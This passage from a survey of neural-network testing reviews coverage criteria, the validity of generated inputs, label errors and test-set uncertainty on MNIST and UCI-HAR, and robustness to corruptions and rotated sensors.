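Other tools and criteria soon followed. *TensorFuzz* (2018) adapted coverage-guided fuzzing, which makes many random changes to inputs and keeps the changed inputs that reach something new. Another group divided the range of outputs each neuron produced during training into k sections and counted how many sections the tests reached. It also counted outputs above or below that range. A later criterion, surprise coverage, measures how far the network's response to a test lies from its responses to the training data.

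### One tool on clothing and motion data

In a 2021 tutorial, Berthier and colleagues ran the testing tool DeepConcolic on both Fashion-MNIST and UCI-HAR. The tutorial offers a rare chance to see what happens when a testing method is moved from images to sensor features.

DeepConcolic first picks a target, such as a neuron that no test has activated. It then looks for a small change to an existing input that would reach the target. One of its search methods changes as few input values as possible (the L0 measure). Another describes part of the network with linear equations and solves for a new input close to the old one under the L∞ norm. The oracle rejects the new input if it is too far from the original. Otherwise, the new input counts as an adversarial example if the network labels it differently from the original.

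The Fashion-MNIST experiment started with one picture, which activated 36.5% of the network's 26,916 neurons. After 100 attempts, the tool had produced 92 new pictures, four of them adversarial, and raised coverage to 56.9%. Most of the new pictures were the original with a few pixels brightened or darkened. The first differed from it by one pixel, yet activated 126 more neurons. Coverage can therefore rise without the tests including new kinds of clothing.

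For UCI-HAR, Berthier and colleagues used a network with 482 neurons that takes the 561 features as input.

| Criterion | Measure of change | Starting windows | Attempts | New tests | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage | L0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 99.4% → 100% |
| Neuron coverage | L∞ | 1 | 100 | 0 | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| Feature-based | L0 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Feature-based | L0 | 100 | 1,000 | 111 | 40.0% → 88.9% |
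| Feature-based | L∞ | 100 | 100 | 74 | 40.0% → 40.0% |

None of the new tests was adversarial.

A single window of motion data reached 99.4% neuron coverage. Berthier and colleagues trace this to the way the network stores its layers. All but the last have the ReLU function built in, which replaces negative values with zero before the tool reads them. The tool apparently counts zero as active, so every neuron in those layers counts as covered whatever the input. The score fits this explanation. The four ReLU layers have 476 neurons and the last layer has six, one for each activity, so 99.4% means 479 active neurons, which is all 476 plus three of the last six. Any window would have scored nearly the same. The Fashion-MNIST network also uses ReLU but stores it in separate layers, which probably explains why its coverage started at a more believable 36.5%.

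The researchers concluded that neuron coverage was unsuitable for this network and turned to a criterion based on "hidden features". For each of the five layers, they used principal component analysis to find the three directions in which the layer's outputs vary most over the training data. They divided each direction into three intervals. The middle one contains every value that occurred in training, and the outer two contain anything lower or higher. This gives 45 intervals in total, and coverage is the share of them that the tests reach.

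One ordinary window reaches the 15 middle intervals out of 45. A hundred windows reached 18, and the 111 new tests raised this to 40, or 88.9%. The other 30 intervals lie outside the range of values the network produced in training, so the tool could raise the score only by pushing the network beyond that range. The result shows that small changes to real windows can do this in most of the measured directions. The score does not cover the directions left out, which account for 24% to 39% of the variation in each layer.

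Finding no adversarial examples is weak evidence that the network is robust. If the 111 tests were a random sample of the inputs that matter, finding no errors would suggest an error rate below about 3%. But the tool chose them to reach particular intervals and derived them all from the same 100 windows. Elsewhere in the tutorial, Berthier and colleagues plot another set of generated inputs for the same network, in which 54 were misclassified and 1,714 were not. A search aimed directly at errors finds far more, as PGD did on Wong and Kolter's ordinary UCI-HAR network.

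The starting windows may also have been unusually easy. The tool reports 7,724 training windows, three-quarters of the dataset, but the official training set has only 7,352. The researchers therefore can't have used the official split by person, and some test windows may overlap with training windows.

Another experiment in the tutorial shows that testing can keep finding errors after every neuron has been activated. The researchers tested a recurrent network, which reads its input as a sequence, on Fashion-MNIST. The first 1,000 tests activated every neuron and produced 149 adversarial examples. After 10,000 tests there were 1,606, though only 51 were unique. A tester who stopped at full neuron coverage would have run only a tenth of the tests and stopped while errors were still appearing at about the same rate. Coverage under a stricter criterion, which tracks the network's memory over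 time, was 79% after the first 1,000 tests and 98% by the end, so a tester using it would at least have had a reason to continue.

### Features that contradict each other

A test is useful only if its input is valid, meaning that it could occur in the task and still has the label assigned to it. Berthier and colleagues distinguish images from motion data on this point, writing that "any combination of colour for every pixel constitutes a valid image". The 561 motion features in each UCI-HAR example constrain one another because they are all computed from the same short recording.

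Take the minimum, mean and maximum of one acceleration signal over a window. The mean of a set of readings can never be larger than the largest reading or smaller than the smallest. Anyone who wants to check this on UCI-HAR has to undo the scaling first. If the scaling maps the smallest raw value of a feature, a, to −1 and the largest, b, to 1, then a scaled value s stands for the raw value

a + (s + 1)(b − a)/2.

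Suppose a person stands almost still. The raw ranges below are invented but plausible for body acceleration measured in g.

| Feature | Raw range | Raw value | Scaled value | Scaled value after the change | Raw value after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | −1 to 0 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Mean | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Maximum | 0 to 1 | 0.01 | −0.98 | −0.98 | 0.01 |

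The change affects one feature and stays within the L∞ budget of 0.05 that Wong and Kolter used. Afterwards the average reading is 0.02 g and the largest is 0.01 g, which no movement can produce. The problem is not visible in the scaled values because each feature has its own scale. Even in the real window, the scaled minimum (0.98) is far above the scaled maximum (−0.98).

A changed mean is most likely to fall outside the minimum and maximum for sitting, standing and lying down, where the readings barely vary. In a window of walking, the minimum might be −0.4 g and the maximum 0.5 g, so the same change would leave the mean between them. But the features must also fit together in other ways. The standard deviation, for instance, can't exceed half the distance between the minimum and maximum, and many of the dataset's hundreds of other features depend on the same readings.

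To remove implausible inputs, Berthier and colleagues added a filter based on the local outlier factor, which compares how densely the training data surround a new input with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. If the data around the new input are much sparser, the tool discards it as an outlier. The filter used 3,000 training windows and measured closeness by the angle between inputs, each treated as a list of 561 numbers (cosine distance).

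This filter would almost certainly accept the impossible window above. If a typical scaled feature has a size of about 0.7, the whole list has a Euclidean length of about 17. Changing one entry by 0.05 then alters the cosine distance by less than 0.00001, so the altered window is almost indistinguishable from the real one by this measure. The filter can catch inputs that are unusual overall, but it does not check that a mean is below the maximum.

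The researchers also compared histograms of 32 features for generated and real windows. The histograms show whether each feature has an ordinary value, but not whether the combination of values is realistic. Berthier and colleagues say that sensor-data experts would surely use more advanced checks.

A safer generator would change the 128 readings of each signal and recompute the features, so that no signal's mean could exceed its maximum. This would work better with random changes than with DeepConcolic's linear equations, because features such as energy and correlation are not linear in the readings. Some contradictions would remain. For example, if a generator made the total acceleration jump for a fiftieth of a second without changing the body acceleration, the difference between them, which represents gravity, would jump too.

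Impossible inputs distort testing in two ways. If the network gets one wrong, engineers may spend time on an error that no user will ever meet. If it gets one right, the tool still adds it to the test set and may report higher coverage. (For security the same inputs may still be worth testing, because an attacker need not move the phone to produce them.)

### Whether people accept generated digits

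Any combination of pixels is a valid image only in the sense that a computer can display it. Most combinations look like television static, and nobody could say which digit or garment they show. Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella use a stricter definition in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, where an input is valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They check separately whether that label matches the original.

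Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on three image datasets, including MNIST. For MNIST, each generator had to turn handwritten fives into 100 images that a trained network no longer classified as fives. They then paid 220 people on a crowdsourcing site to say which digit they saw, or that the image was not a handwritten digit. Two people judged each image, and each survey included one question with an obvious answer to catch careless participants. The figures below leave out images on which the two people disagreed about validity, which made up between 1% and 7% of each generator's images.

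| Generator | What it changes | Accepted as a digit | Of those, still a five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepXplore | Brightness and patches of pixels | 81% | 92% |
| DLFuzz | Faint noise on the pixels | 100% | 99% |
| Sinvad | The code from which a generative network draws a digit | 100% | 58% |
| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of a generative network | 99% | 54% |
| DeepJanus | The control points of a digit's outline | 100% | 93% |

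On average, people accepted 96% of the images, close to what the tutorial assumes. Multiplying the last two columns, however, shows that people still read only about three-quarters of the supposed errors as a five, averaged over the five tools. For the two tools based on generative networks, the figure was a little over half. Many of the remaining images had become clear pictures of another digit, as in the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, so the network may have read them correctly.

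DLFuzz did best because it makes very small changes. This supports using a distance limit, like the Liverpool tool's, as a rough check of validity for images. DeepXplore at most limited individual changes, which could add up. Its brightness setting turned some digits into almost entirely white or black squares.

MNIST is also the easiest of the datasets for this purpose. On photographs of house numbers, people accepted an average of 81% of the generated images, but only about 38% of the accepted images kept their label. For Sinvad, people accepted 90% of the images, and 9% of those kept their label. Riccio and Tonella started from a single digit and tested one network per dataset, so the exact percentages could differ for other digits, but the gap between the datasets is too large for this to explain easily.

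The study also tested two automatic filters that, like the filter for UCI-HAR, check how closely an input resembles the training data. Both use a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, and reject any image it reconstructs poorly. Across all datasets and tools, the filters matched human judgments 78% of the time, but on DeepXplore's digits they did far worse than guessing. People accepted 75 of these images and rejected 18. One filter accepted 10 of the 75 and the other accepted 15, while both accepted all 18 that people had rejected.

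Real MNIST digits have a perfectly even background, so the filters treat a readable digit with faint noise as foreign. A nearly blank square is probably easy to redraw. The result also casts doubt on an earlier study by Dola and colleagues, who used one of these filters to argue that test generators produce many invalid inputs and that these inputs inflate coverage, because some of the inputs they counted as invalid may have been readable.

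People can't judge UCI-HAR's features by eye, so researchers need physical and mathematical checks to determine whether any recording could have produced the numbers.

### The dispute over coverage

For a tool that produces only valid inputs, the coverage score is useful if higher coverage goes with more errors found or a more robust network. Several groups tested this, often on MNIST, and most found little connection.

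*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) gave an early reason to doubt these criteria. Adversarial examples occur throughout the small regions into which the criteria divide a network's behaviour, while natural inputs are very sparse there. A tool that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find them in any region. The short paper concludes that earlier successes were more likely due to the search for errors than to high coverage.

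Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 100 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained 25 networks of various designs, attacked each with three methods, and retrained each on the results of each attack to get the other 75. They then calculated eight coverage criteria and two measures of robustness for every network. They compared the coverage criteria with the robustness measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The correlation was limited, and improving coverage did not help improve robustness.

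The measures of robustness in this study are rough. One multiplies together the most that each layer can magnify a change, which can greatly overstate how much the whole network magnifies it. The other estimates the smallest damaging change statistically. Errors in these measures would weaken any correlation with coverage, so the result is less decisive than the size of the study suggests. The work took more than 6,000 GPU hours, even on such small images.

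Harel-Canada and colleagues avoided this problem by counting errors directly. They took two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, and added a second goal of spreading activity more evenly over the neurons to raise coverage. By varying the weight of this goal, they produced 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight networks, four of them trained on MNIST. They calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only two were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative.

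Both strong correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from a single MNIST network under Carlini and Wagner's attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. Under PGD, the correlations for the same network and thresholds were −0.16 and −0.10. A researcher who had tried only Carlini and Wagner's attack on that network would have had good evidence that coverage works.

Average attack success fell from 65% to 35% as the weight of the coverage goal increased from zero to its maximum. Part of this fall may have happened simply because one search had to pursue two goals, so the negative correlations don't show that coverage itself is harmful. The experiment does show convincingly that raising coverage is a poor way to find adversarial examples. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and don't call neuron coverage useless. They also found that raising coverage pushed the networks towards certain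 labels and tended to make the images less natural. They left MNIST out of the test of naturalness because their measures were designed for photographs with a foreground and background.

Two more studies support the same conclusion. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation with gradient-based attacks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated that work and reports that the earlier study found the coverage-guided method less effective.

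Defenders of coverage have responded partly by proposing new criteria. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which drops the threshold and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) showed that this creates a new problem, because adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of 5 and −5, reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests.

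Yuan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, the tool keeps all four tests and the score is 62.5. If 10 and −10 come first, it ignores the other two and the score is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet 20 times and found that order alone could lower the score by as much as 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop testing, which was the original purpose of coverage.

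Kim and colleagues still defend the general idea of coverage. They argue that it measures how broadly a set of tests exercises a network, and that finding errors is a separate goal. A set made up only of adversarial examples finds many errors but may leave ordinary behaviour untested. On this view, Harel-Canada and colleagues judged coverage by a task it was never suited to. This seems a fair defence of coverage as a description of a test set. But it doesn't justify the tools that raised coverage to find errors, and showing that a test set's breadth is useful still requires other evidence.

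Kim and colleagues recommend seeded faults as evidence of how good a set of tests is. A program makes many copies of a network, each with a deliberate mistake of a kind developers make, such as a badly chosen training setting. A good set of tests should expose many of the faulty copies. In a small trial with 101 faulty networks for CIFAR-10, the ordinary test images exposed 44. Versions of those images with small adversarial changes, none of which changed the original network's answer, exposed 46. The difference is tiny, but it does not support Yuan and colleagues' assumption that the altered images were the weaker tests. A benchmark of real faults would be better still, but Kim and colleagues say no comprehensive one exists.

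Another approach measures robustness around each input instead of neuron coverage. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels in each direction. They scored each image by the share of its versions, including the original, that the network classified correctly. If the network gets the original and four of five altered versions right, the score is 5/6, or 83%. They counted images that scored below a chosen limit, such as 75%, as weak points. Their tools for finding weak points worked well on Fashion-MNIST and two sets of colour photographs. Unlike neuron coverage, the score directly measures correct classification, but it assumes that a rotated picture keeps its label.

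*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still holds that coverage should be based on neuron activity. *FuzzInsight* (2026) compared seven old and new criteria on MNIST and three harder image datasets. The new ones include surprise coverage and a measure of how widely the tests spread around the centre of each class. They use a summary of the network's response, usually from a late layer, and don't need to track every neuron.

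The criteria differed mainly in running time. Averaged over the four datasets, a run took about two hours with the class-centre measure, nearly nine times as long with neuron coverage, and more than two days with the criterion that divides each neuron's range into sections. The researchers then retrained the networks on the generated images and tested them on other generated images. Accuracy on these rose by 77.5 percentage points on average and fell by only 0.37 points on the original test images, with modest differences between the criteria.

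If all seven criteria lead to similar gains, the sensible choice is the one that needs the least computation. But coverage may contribute little to those gains. Training on altered images usually improves performance on other images altered in the same way, and all 21 combinations of settings in the study used a coverage criterion. Making the same kinds of changes at random, without a criterion, would show how much the criteria add.

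## Errors in the datasets, and tests on altered versions of them

An error rate means little if the test labels are wrong, or if researchers have gradually fitted their methods to the test data. Researchers have checked MNIST for both problems. For UCI-HAR, the main question is how much a score depends on which people are in the test set.

### The recovered MNIST digits

Hundreds of papers report results on the same 10,000 test digits. When researchers keep the version of a method that scores best on them, part of the gain may be luck with those images. Researchers can check for this directly with the 50,000 test digits that LeCun and colleagues never released, because nobody could have tuned a method to them.

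After reconstructing these digits, Yadav and Bottou trained many classifiers on the usual training set and tested them on both groups. The reconstruction hardly affects the comparison. A LeNet-5 network misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 0.81% of the reconstructions of them.

| Classifier | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k-nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
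| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Committee of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every classifier does slightly worse on the recovered digits, but only VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swap places in the ranking, and their scores on the official set differ by four images. Overuse of the official set may not explain the whole increase in error, because the error of the k-nearest-neighbours method also rose. That method labels a digit by the most similar training digits and has very little to tune. The official digits may be a little easier.

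Yadav and Bottou explain why rankings last longer than scores. An error rate of 1% on 10,000 images has a margin of about ±0.2 points. But two classifiers tested on the same images face the same difficult digits, so only the images on which one is right and the other wrong matter for the comparison. Let n₁₂ be the number that only the first classifier misreads and n₂₁ the number that only the second misreads. The first is worse, with 95% confidence, if

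n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 √(n₁₂ + n₂₁).

Suppose the first classifier makes 200 errors and the second 170, with n₁₂ = 40 and n₂₁ = 10. The difference of 30 exceeds the 12 that the formula requires, even though the separate margins around 2.0% and 1.7% overlap. The paper adds that four extra errors can be enough, but this is true only if the better classifier makes no mistakes that the other avoids, which is unlikely for two networks as different as VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

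These experiments measure ordinary errors, without attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to robust error. Studies that use the whole test set therefore estimate robust error more precisely than those that use a small part of it. If an attack fools a network on 10 of 100 images, the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points.

### Wrong labels

A classifier that reads a mislabelled digit correctly is marked wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for such digits by training a network and flagging test images for which it gave the official label a much lower probability than another label. They then showed each flagged image to five paid workers and counted the official label as an error if fewer than three agreed with it.

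For MNIST, the program flagged 100 images and the workers confirmed 15 errors, or 0.15% of the test set. In ten of these cases most workers preferred the label the program suggested, in three they saw neither the original nor the suggested digit, and in two they reached no majority. MNIST had the lowest error rate of the ten datasets in the study, compared with 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.83% for ImageNet. These rates are lower limits because nobody checked the images the program did not flag.

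Fifteen images are a lot compared with the differences between top models. The committee in the table above makes 24 errors, so wrong labels could account for more than half of them. With so few errors left, a new method may gain a few images by reproducing the labellers' mistakes. The problem is minor for robustness research, where the counts are much larger. Wong and Kolter's proof left 171 digits undecided, and the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues ran on their network fooled it on more than 1,000.

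Northcutt and colleagues did not examine UCI-HAR, where paid workers would need the original videos to check a label.

### Splitting the recordings by person

Pebrianto compared eight classifiers on UCI-HAR: four classical methods that used 153 statistics computed afresh from the nine sensor channels, and four neural networks that used the readings themselves. In the main test, Pebrianto divided the 30 people into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four.

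The measure was macro-F1. For each activity, precision P is the share of windows given that label that really show the activity, and recall R is the share of the activity's windows that the classifier finds. The two combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro-F1 is the average over the activities, so a rare activity counts as much as a common one.

To measure the effect of ignoring who made the recordings, Pebrianto also tested one network with windows split at random. Its score rose from 0.935 to 0.967, roughly halving its distance from a perfect score. This rise was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the eight classifiers on the split by person, which scored 0.936 and 0.910.

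Overlapping windows are an obvious cause, but they can't be the only one. Pebrianto repeated the comparison on KU-HAR, a dataset of 18 activities with recordings from 89 people, and cut those recordings into windows that do not overlap. The same network still rose from 0.801 to 0.894. It probably learned how particular people move. Saha, Malik and Saha (2025), in *Activity and Subject Detection for UCI HAR Dataset*, trained a network to tell which of the 30 volunteers had produced a window, and it was right 80% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. (They split the windows at random, so overlap helped this network as well.)

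Pebrianto cites a peer-reviewed 2024 article in the journal *Algorithms*, in which Saeed Ur Rehman and colleagues had already found substantially higher scores with random splits than when they tested on one left-out person at a time.

The errors on UCI-HAR were mostly confusions between sitting and standing. The network with the highest score recognised 88% of the sitting windows and 82% of the standing windows, compared with at least 96.5% for each of the three kinds of walking. Anguita and colleagues reported the same confusion in 2013 for a much older type of classifier, which supports their view that it comes from wearing the phone at the waist.

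On UCI-HAR, the best neural network scored 0.936, while LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.929. On KU-HAR, LightGBM led by 0.857 to 0.828. Neither lead is secure, because Pebrianto used a single random starting point and did no tuning. Scores on KU-HAR also varied by more than 0.1 between test groups, largely because one participant supplied about 1,900 windows, ten times the typical number, and every classifier did badly when that person was in the test group. The results are a good reason not to assume that networks are better, but only a weak reason to prefer decision trees.

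A network's rank can also depend on how the data is split. The network that ranked first when every person took a turn in the test set ranked sixth of eight on the official test set of nine people, with a score of 0.900.

### What nine people can tell us

The official test set has 2,947 windows, and it is tempting to treat them as 2,947 independent trials. At an accuracy of 95%, the standard error would then be

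√(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,947) ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4 percentage points. But a person who sits in an unusual way does so in every window. If accuracy differs between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error for new people is about

5 / √9 ≈ 1.7 points.

Two standard errors either way give a margin of about 3.3 points instead of 0.8.

The 5 points are an assumption, but not an exaggerated one. Pebrianto's scores for the network in the split comparison had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across test groups of about six people. If people vary independently, the standard deviation for a single person would be roughly 3.4 × √6, or 8 points. (This is a rough estimate, since the training data also changed from group to group.)

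The uncertainty from testing on only nine people is much larger than some of the differences that researchers discuss in robustness results on UCI-HAR. Wong and Kolter's attack and proof put the robust error between 21.52% and 21.90%. Those limits are correct for the test windows, but the error on nine other people could easily be several points higher or lower.

Comparing classifiers on the same people helps, as it does with digits, but it has to be done person by person. If one defence beats another by a point for each of the nine people, the result is fairly convincing, even if the people differ a lot. An advantage that comes entirely from nine extra points for one person could disappear with another group of volunteers.

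MNIST has a milder version of the problem. Its test digits come from about 300 writers, and 48 of them wrote half the set.

### Damaged digits

A new test set from the same source still contains clean, centred digits. Mu and Gilmer (2019) created *MNIST-C* to test how classifiers cope with image corruption that could occur outside the laboratory. They collected 31 ways of corrupting an image and selected 15 that covered a broad range, lowered the accuracy of networks and left the digit readable. They judged readability by eye and did not measure how well other people could read the images.

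They then tested an ordinary convolutional network alongside several designs meant to withstand attacks. The table covers the ordinary network, a network trained against PGD attacks using Mądry and colleagues' method, and ABS, a design by Schott and colleagues that models how each digit looks.

| Change to the test digits | Ordinary network | Trained against PGD | ABS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.22% | 98.40% | 98.99% |
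| Shot noise (faint random speckle) | 98.26% | 98.05% | 97.34% |
| Impulse noise (random black or white pixels) | 95.20% | 57.47% | 97.10% |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 44.64% | 98.08% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 65.21% | 52.14% |
| Stripe (black and white swapped in a band) | 91.47% | 62.54% | 24.39% |
| Translation (the digit moves sideways or up or down) | 56.33% | 53.75% | 50.24% |
| Edges only | 67.17% | 79.76% | 62.81% |
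| Average over all 15 changes | 90.68% | 78.84% | 81.36% |

(The paper reports slightly higher averages, such as 91.21% for the ordinary network, because it includes the undamaged digits.)

The corruptions multiply the ordinary network's error rate by about 12. More than half of these errors come from two corruptions, translating the digit and reducing it to its edges. These figures depend partly on the severity settings, which Mu and Gilmer chose to expose weaknesses in convolutional networks.

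All five alternatives to the ordinary network that Mu and Gilmer tested had lower average accuracy, and the three trained against attacks made more than twice as many errors as it did. The PGD-trained network did worst when the background changed, and Mu and Gilmer suggest that the thresholds such networks use are the reason. A threshold removes a faint grey, but brightness and fog can make the whole background dark enough to pass it. Impulse noise also causes errors because the network is vulnerable to strong changes in a few pixels, as Schott and colleagues had already found.

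This harm seems to be specific to MNIST. Mu and Gilmer note that adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted versions of the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, where pixel values do not cluster at black and white. A researcher who used MNIST as a proxy for photographs would have wrongly concluded that adversarial training does the same harm there.

A second measure in the paper makes the damage look more dramatic. For each corruption c, relative corruption error divides the extra errors of a classifier f by those of the ordinary network b:

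(E_c(f) − E_clean(f)) / (E_c(b) − E_clean(b)).

The PGD-trained network averages 449%. Brightness alone accounts for about 189 of these percentage points, because it lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by only 1.9 points and the formula divides by that drop. Average accuracy is a more balanced measure.

Training on corrupted digits improves accuracy more on the same type of corruption than on new types. When Mu and Gilmer continued the ordinary network's training on one type of corruption and tested it on that same type, average accuracy rose to 99.15%. When they trained it on all types except the one in the test, the average rose by only 1.4 points, and accuracy on some types fell, including a drop from 91.47% to 75.36% on striped digits. Studies that retrain a network on altered images and then test it on the same kinds of alteration, as *FuzzInsight* did, therefore provide little evidence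 of how it would handle new kinds.

### Shifts, noise and other versions of the test

Another network also did poorly on translated digits. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) moved 2,000 test digits three pixels to the right, a change people would hardly notice, and a classifier trained without such shifts classified only 59.73% of them correctly. LeCun and colleagues had centred every digit, so training on MNIST does little to teach a network that position doesn't matter.

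The same study compared two methods of estimating a classifier's uncertainty under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale from 0 (white) to 1 (black). One classifier classified 90.30% of the noisy digits correctly and the other 47.92%, so the effect of the noise depended heavily on the model. Uncertainty estimates can help detect altered inputs even when the classifier's answers are poor. A randomly chosen shifted digit had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen original 87.5% of the time.

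The difficulty of a noise test also depends on how researchers spread the noise over the image. Levene and Harris multiply the noise for each input by that input's standard deviation. If they calculate the standard deviation for each pixel across the dataset, the borders of MNIST images, which are nearly always white, receive almost no noise. A noise level of 0.2 in their study would then be a much milder test than the same level applied equally to every pixel.

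The name MNIST-C refers both to Mu and Gilmer's dataset and to a different one in *RECAP* (2026), and accuracies on the two are not comparable. The *RECAP* set applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to digits, each at five levels of severity. It includes snow and frost, which Mu and Gilmer left out of their final selection.

Results also depend on which corruptions a test includes. In *uTHCD-C* (2026), a similar test for handwritten Tamil characters, the network EfficientNet correctly classified 71.5% of characters under Gaussian noise, compared with 86.1% for VGG-16. Under Gaussian blur, EfficientNet did better, at 58.5% against 22.9% for VGG-16. An average over ten corruptions does not show this reversal, so the blur results are more useful to a company whose scanner produces blurred images.

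### Turned phones

The most obvious alteration to test on UCI-HAR is a change in how the phone sits on the belt. Maruyama (2025), in *Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition*, trained simple linear classifiers on unaltered recordings and tested them on windows with random rotations, shifts in time and changes in signal strength. A classifier that used the raw readings got 17.7% right, about what it would get by always giving the same answer.

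Maruyama then computed features that these changes cannot affect. Rotation changes the readings on the three axes, but not the overall strength of the signal at each moment,

m(t) = √(x(t)² + y(t)² + z(t)²).

Dividing by the square root of the window's total energy removes any change in signal strength. The last step breaks m(t) into frequency components and keeps only the size of each. A time shift changes when each component peaks but not its size, as long as readings that leave one end of the window return at the other. With these features, accuracy rose to 64.2%.

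The gain is large, but so is the loss of accuracy on ordinary windows. Because the alterations leave nearly all the features unchanged, accuracy on ordinary windows can't be much higher than 64%, unless the two added measures of overall signal strength make a big difference. Anguita and colleagues reached 96% on ordinary windows in 2013. The test is also partly physically unrealistic, because it rotates the accelerometer and the gyroscope independently, although both sit in the same phone.

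*Learning with Category-Equivariant Architectures for Human Activity Recognition* rotates the two sensors together and builds similar protections into a neural network. That network reached 72.6% accuracy on the altered windows, compared with 17.5% for a plain network. A third network, which differed from the plain one only in how it treated the two ends of a window, reached 44.0%. That change should affect only a few readings, so the plain network may have been an unusually weak baseline.

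The protection made still postures harder to recognize. F1 was above 0.9 for all three kinds of walking, but only 0.65 for standing, 0.56 for lying down and 0.36 for sitting. A classifier that ignores the phone's orientation also ignores the direction of gravity, which is the main clue that someone is lying down. Any classifier faces this problem if the phone may be worn at any angle, because a motionless window from a person lying down can look just like one from a person standing with the phone turned sideways.

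Training on rotated recordings is another option, but not a dependable one. *Rotation-Invariant Multi-IMU Activity Recognition under Independent Per-Location Orientation Shifts* (2026) tested it on other datasets, with several sensors on the body, using recordings in which the sensors had moved as well as turned. The training improved four of five ordinary models by 1.4 to 6.9 points and made the fifth 2.9 points worse.

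### Missing and noisy sensors

Saha and colleagues simulated sensor failures in UCI-HAR by removing a total of ten seconds of accelerometer data, gyroscope data or both. This left gaps in about 24% of the windows. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.85% to between 77% and 80%. If the other windows were unaffected, the network got only a quarter to a third of the damaged ones right. The paper doesn't explain what the network received in place of the missing numbers, which may have affected the size of the drop.

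Saha and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by filling the gaps with values from the most similar complete windows, which brought it back to between 88.6% and 93.6%. After this repair, missing gyroscope data reduced accuracy the least. Pebrianto's results are consistent with this. On UCI-HAR, a network that used only the accelerometer scored 0.930, nearly as high as with both sensors, while one that used only the gyroscope scored 0.846.

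Most of the evidence on noise comes from other motion datasets. *Robust Multimodal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition* (2023) adds independent random noise to every channel at every moment and draws gap lengths at random. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) tests its model on the same five types of failure used in training. Mu and Gilmer's experiment with digits suggests that such a test overstates how well a model would handle an unfamiliar fault.

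UCI-HAR's creators filtered out vibrations faster than 20 per second before releasing the readings, which also complicates noise tests. Independent noise added to the released readings contains faster vibrations that the filter would have removed. A realistic test would add the noise before filtering, but that requires the unfiltered recordings.

None of these experiments on motion data included a network trained to resist attacks. It is still unknown whether such training makes motion classifiers more sensitive to ordinary faults, as it does with digit classifiers.

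### Plausible changes or worst cases

Some software-testing researchers think the field pays too much attention to attacks. Arcaini, Bombarda, Gargantini and colleagues argue in *Dealing with Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* that attacks exploit a network's internal structure, so the images they produce may be unlikely to occur in use. Attacks may also miss changes that do occur, such as blur from a moving microscope or a slide with too much dye. The researchers therefore recommend listing the changes that are plausible in a particular field, choosing a realistic range for each, and measuring accuracy across that range.

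Their robustness score is the share of the range in which accuracy stays at or above a minimum Θ:

robustness = (length of the range where accuracy ≥ Θ) / (length of the whole range).

If brightness may vary by 50% either way and accuracy stays acceptable up to 10% either way, the score is 20%. The score is easy to understand, but it depends on the range the tester chooses. Halving the range to 25% either way would double the score to 40% for the same network.

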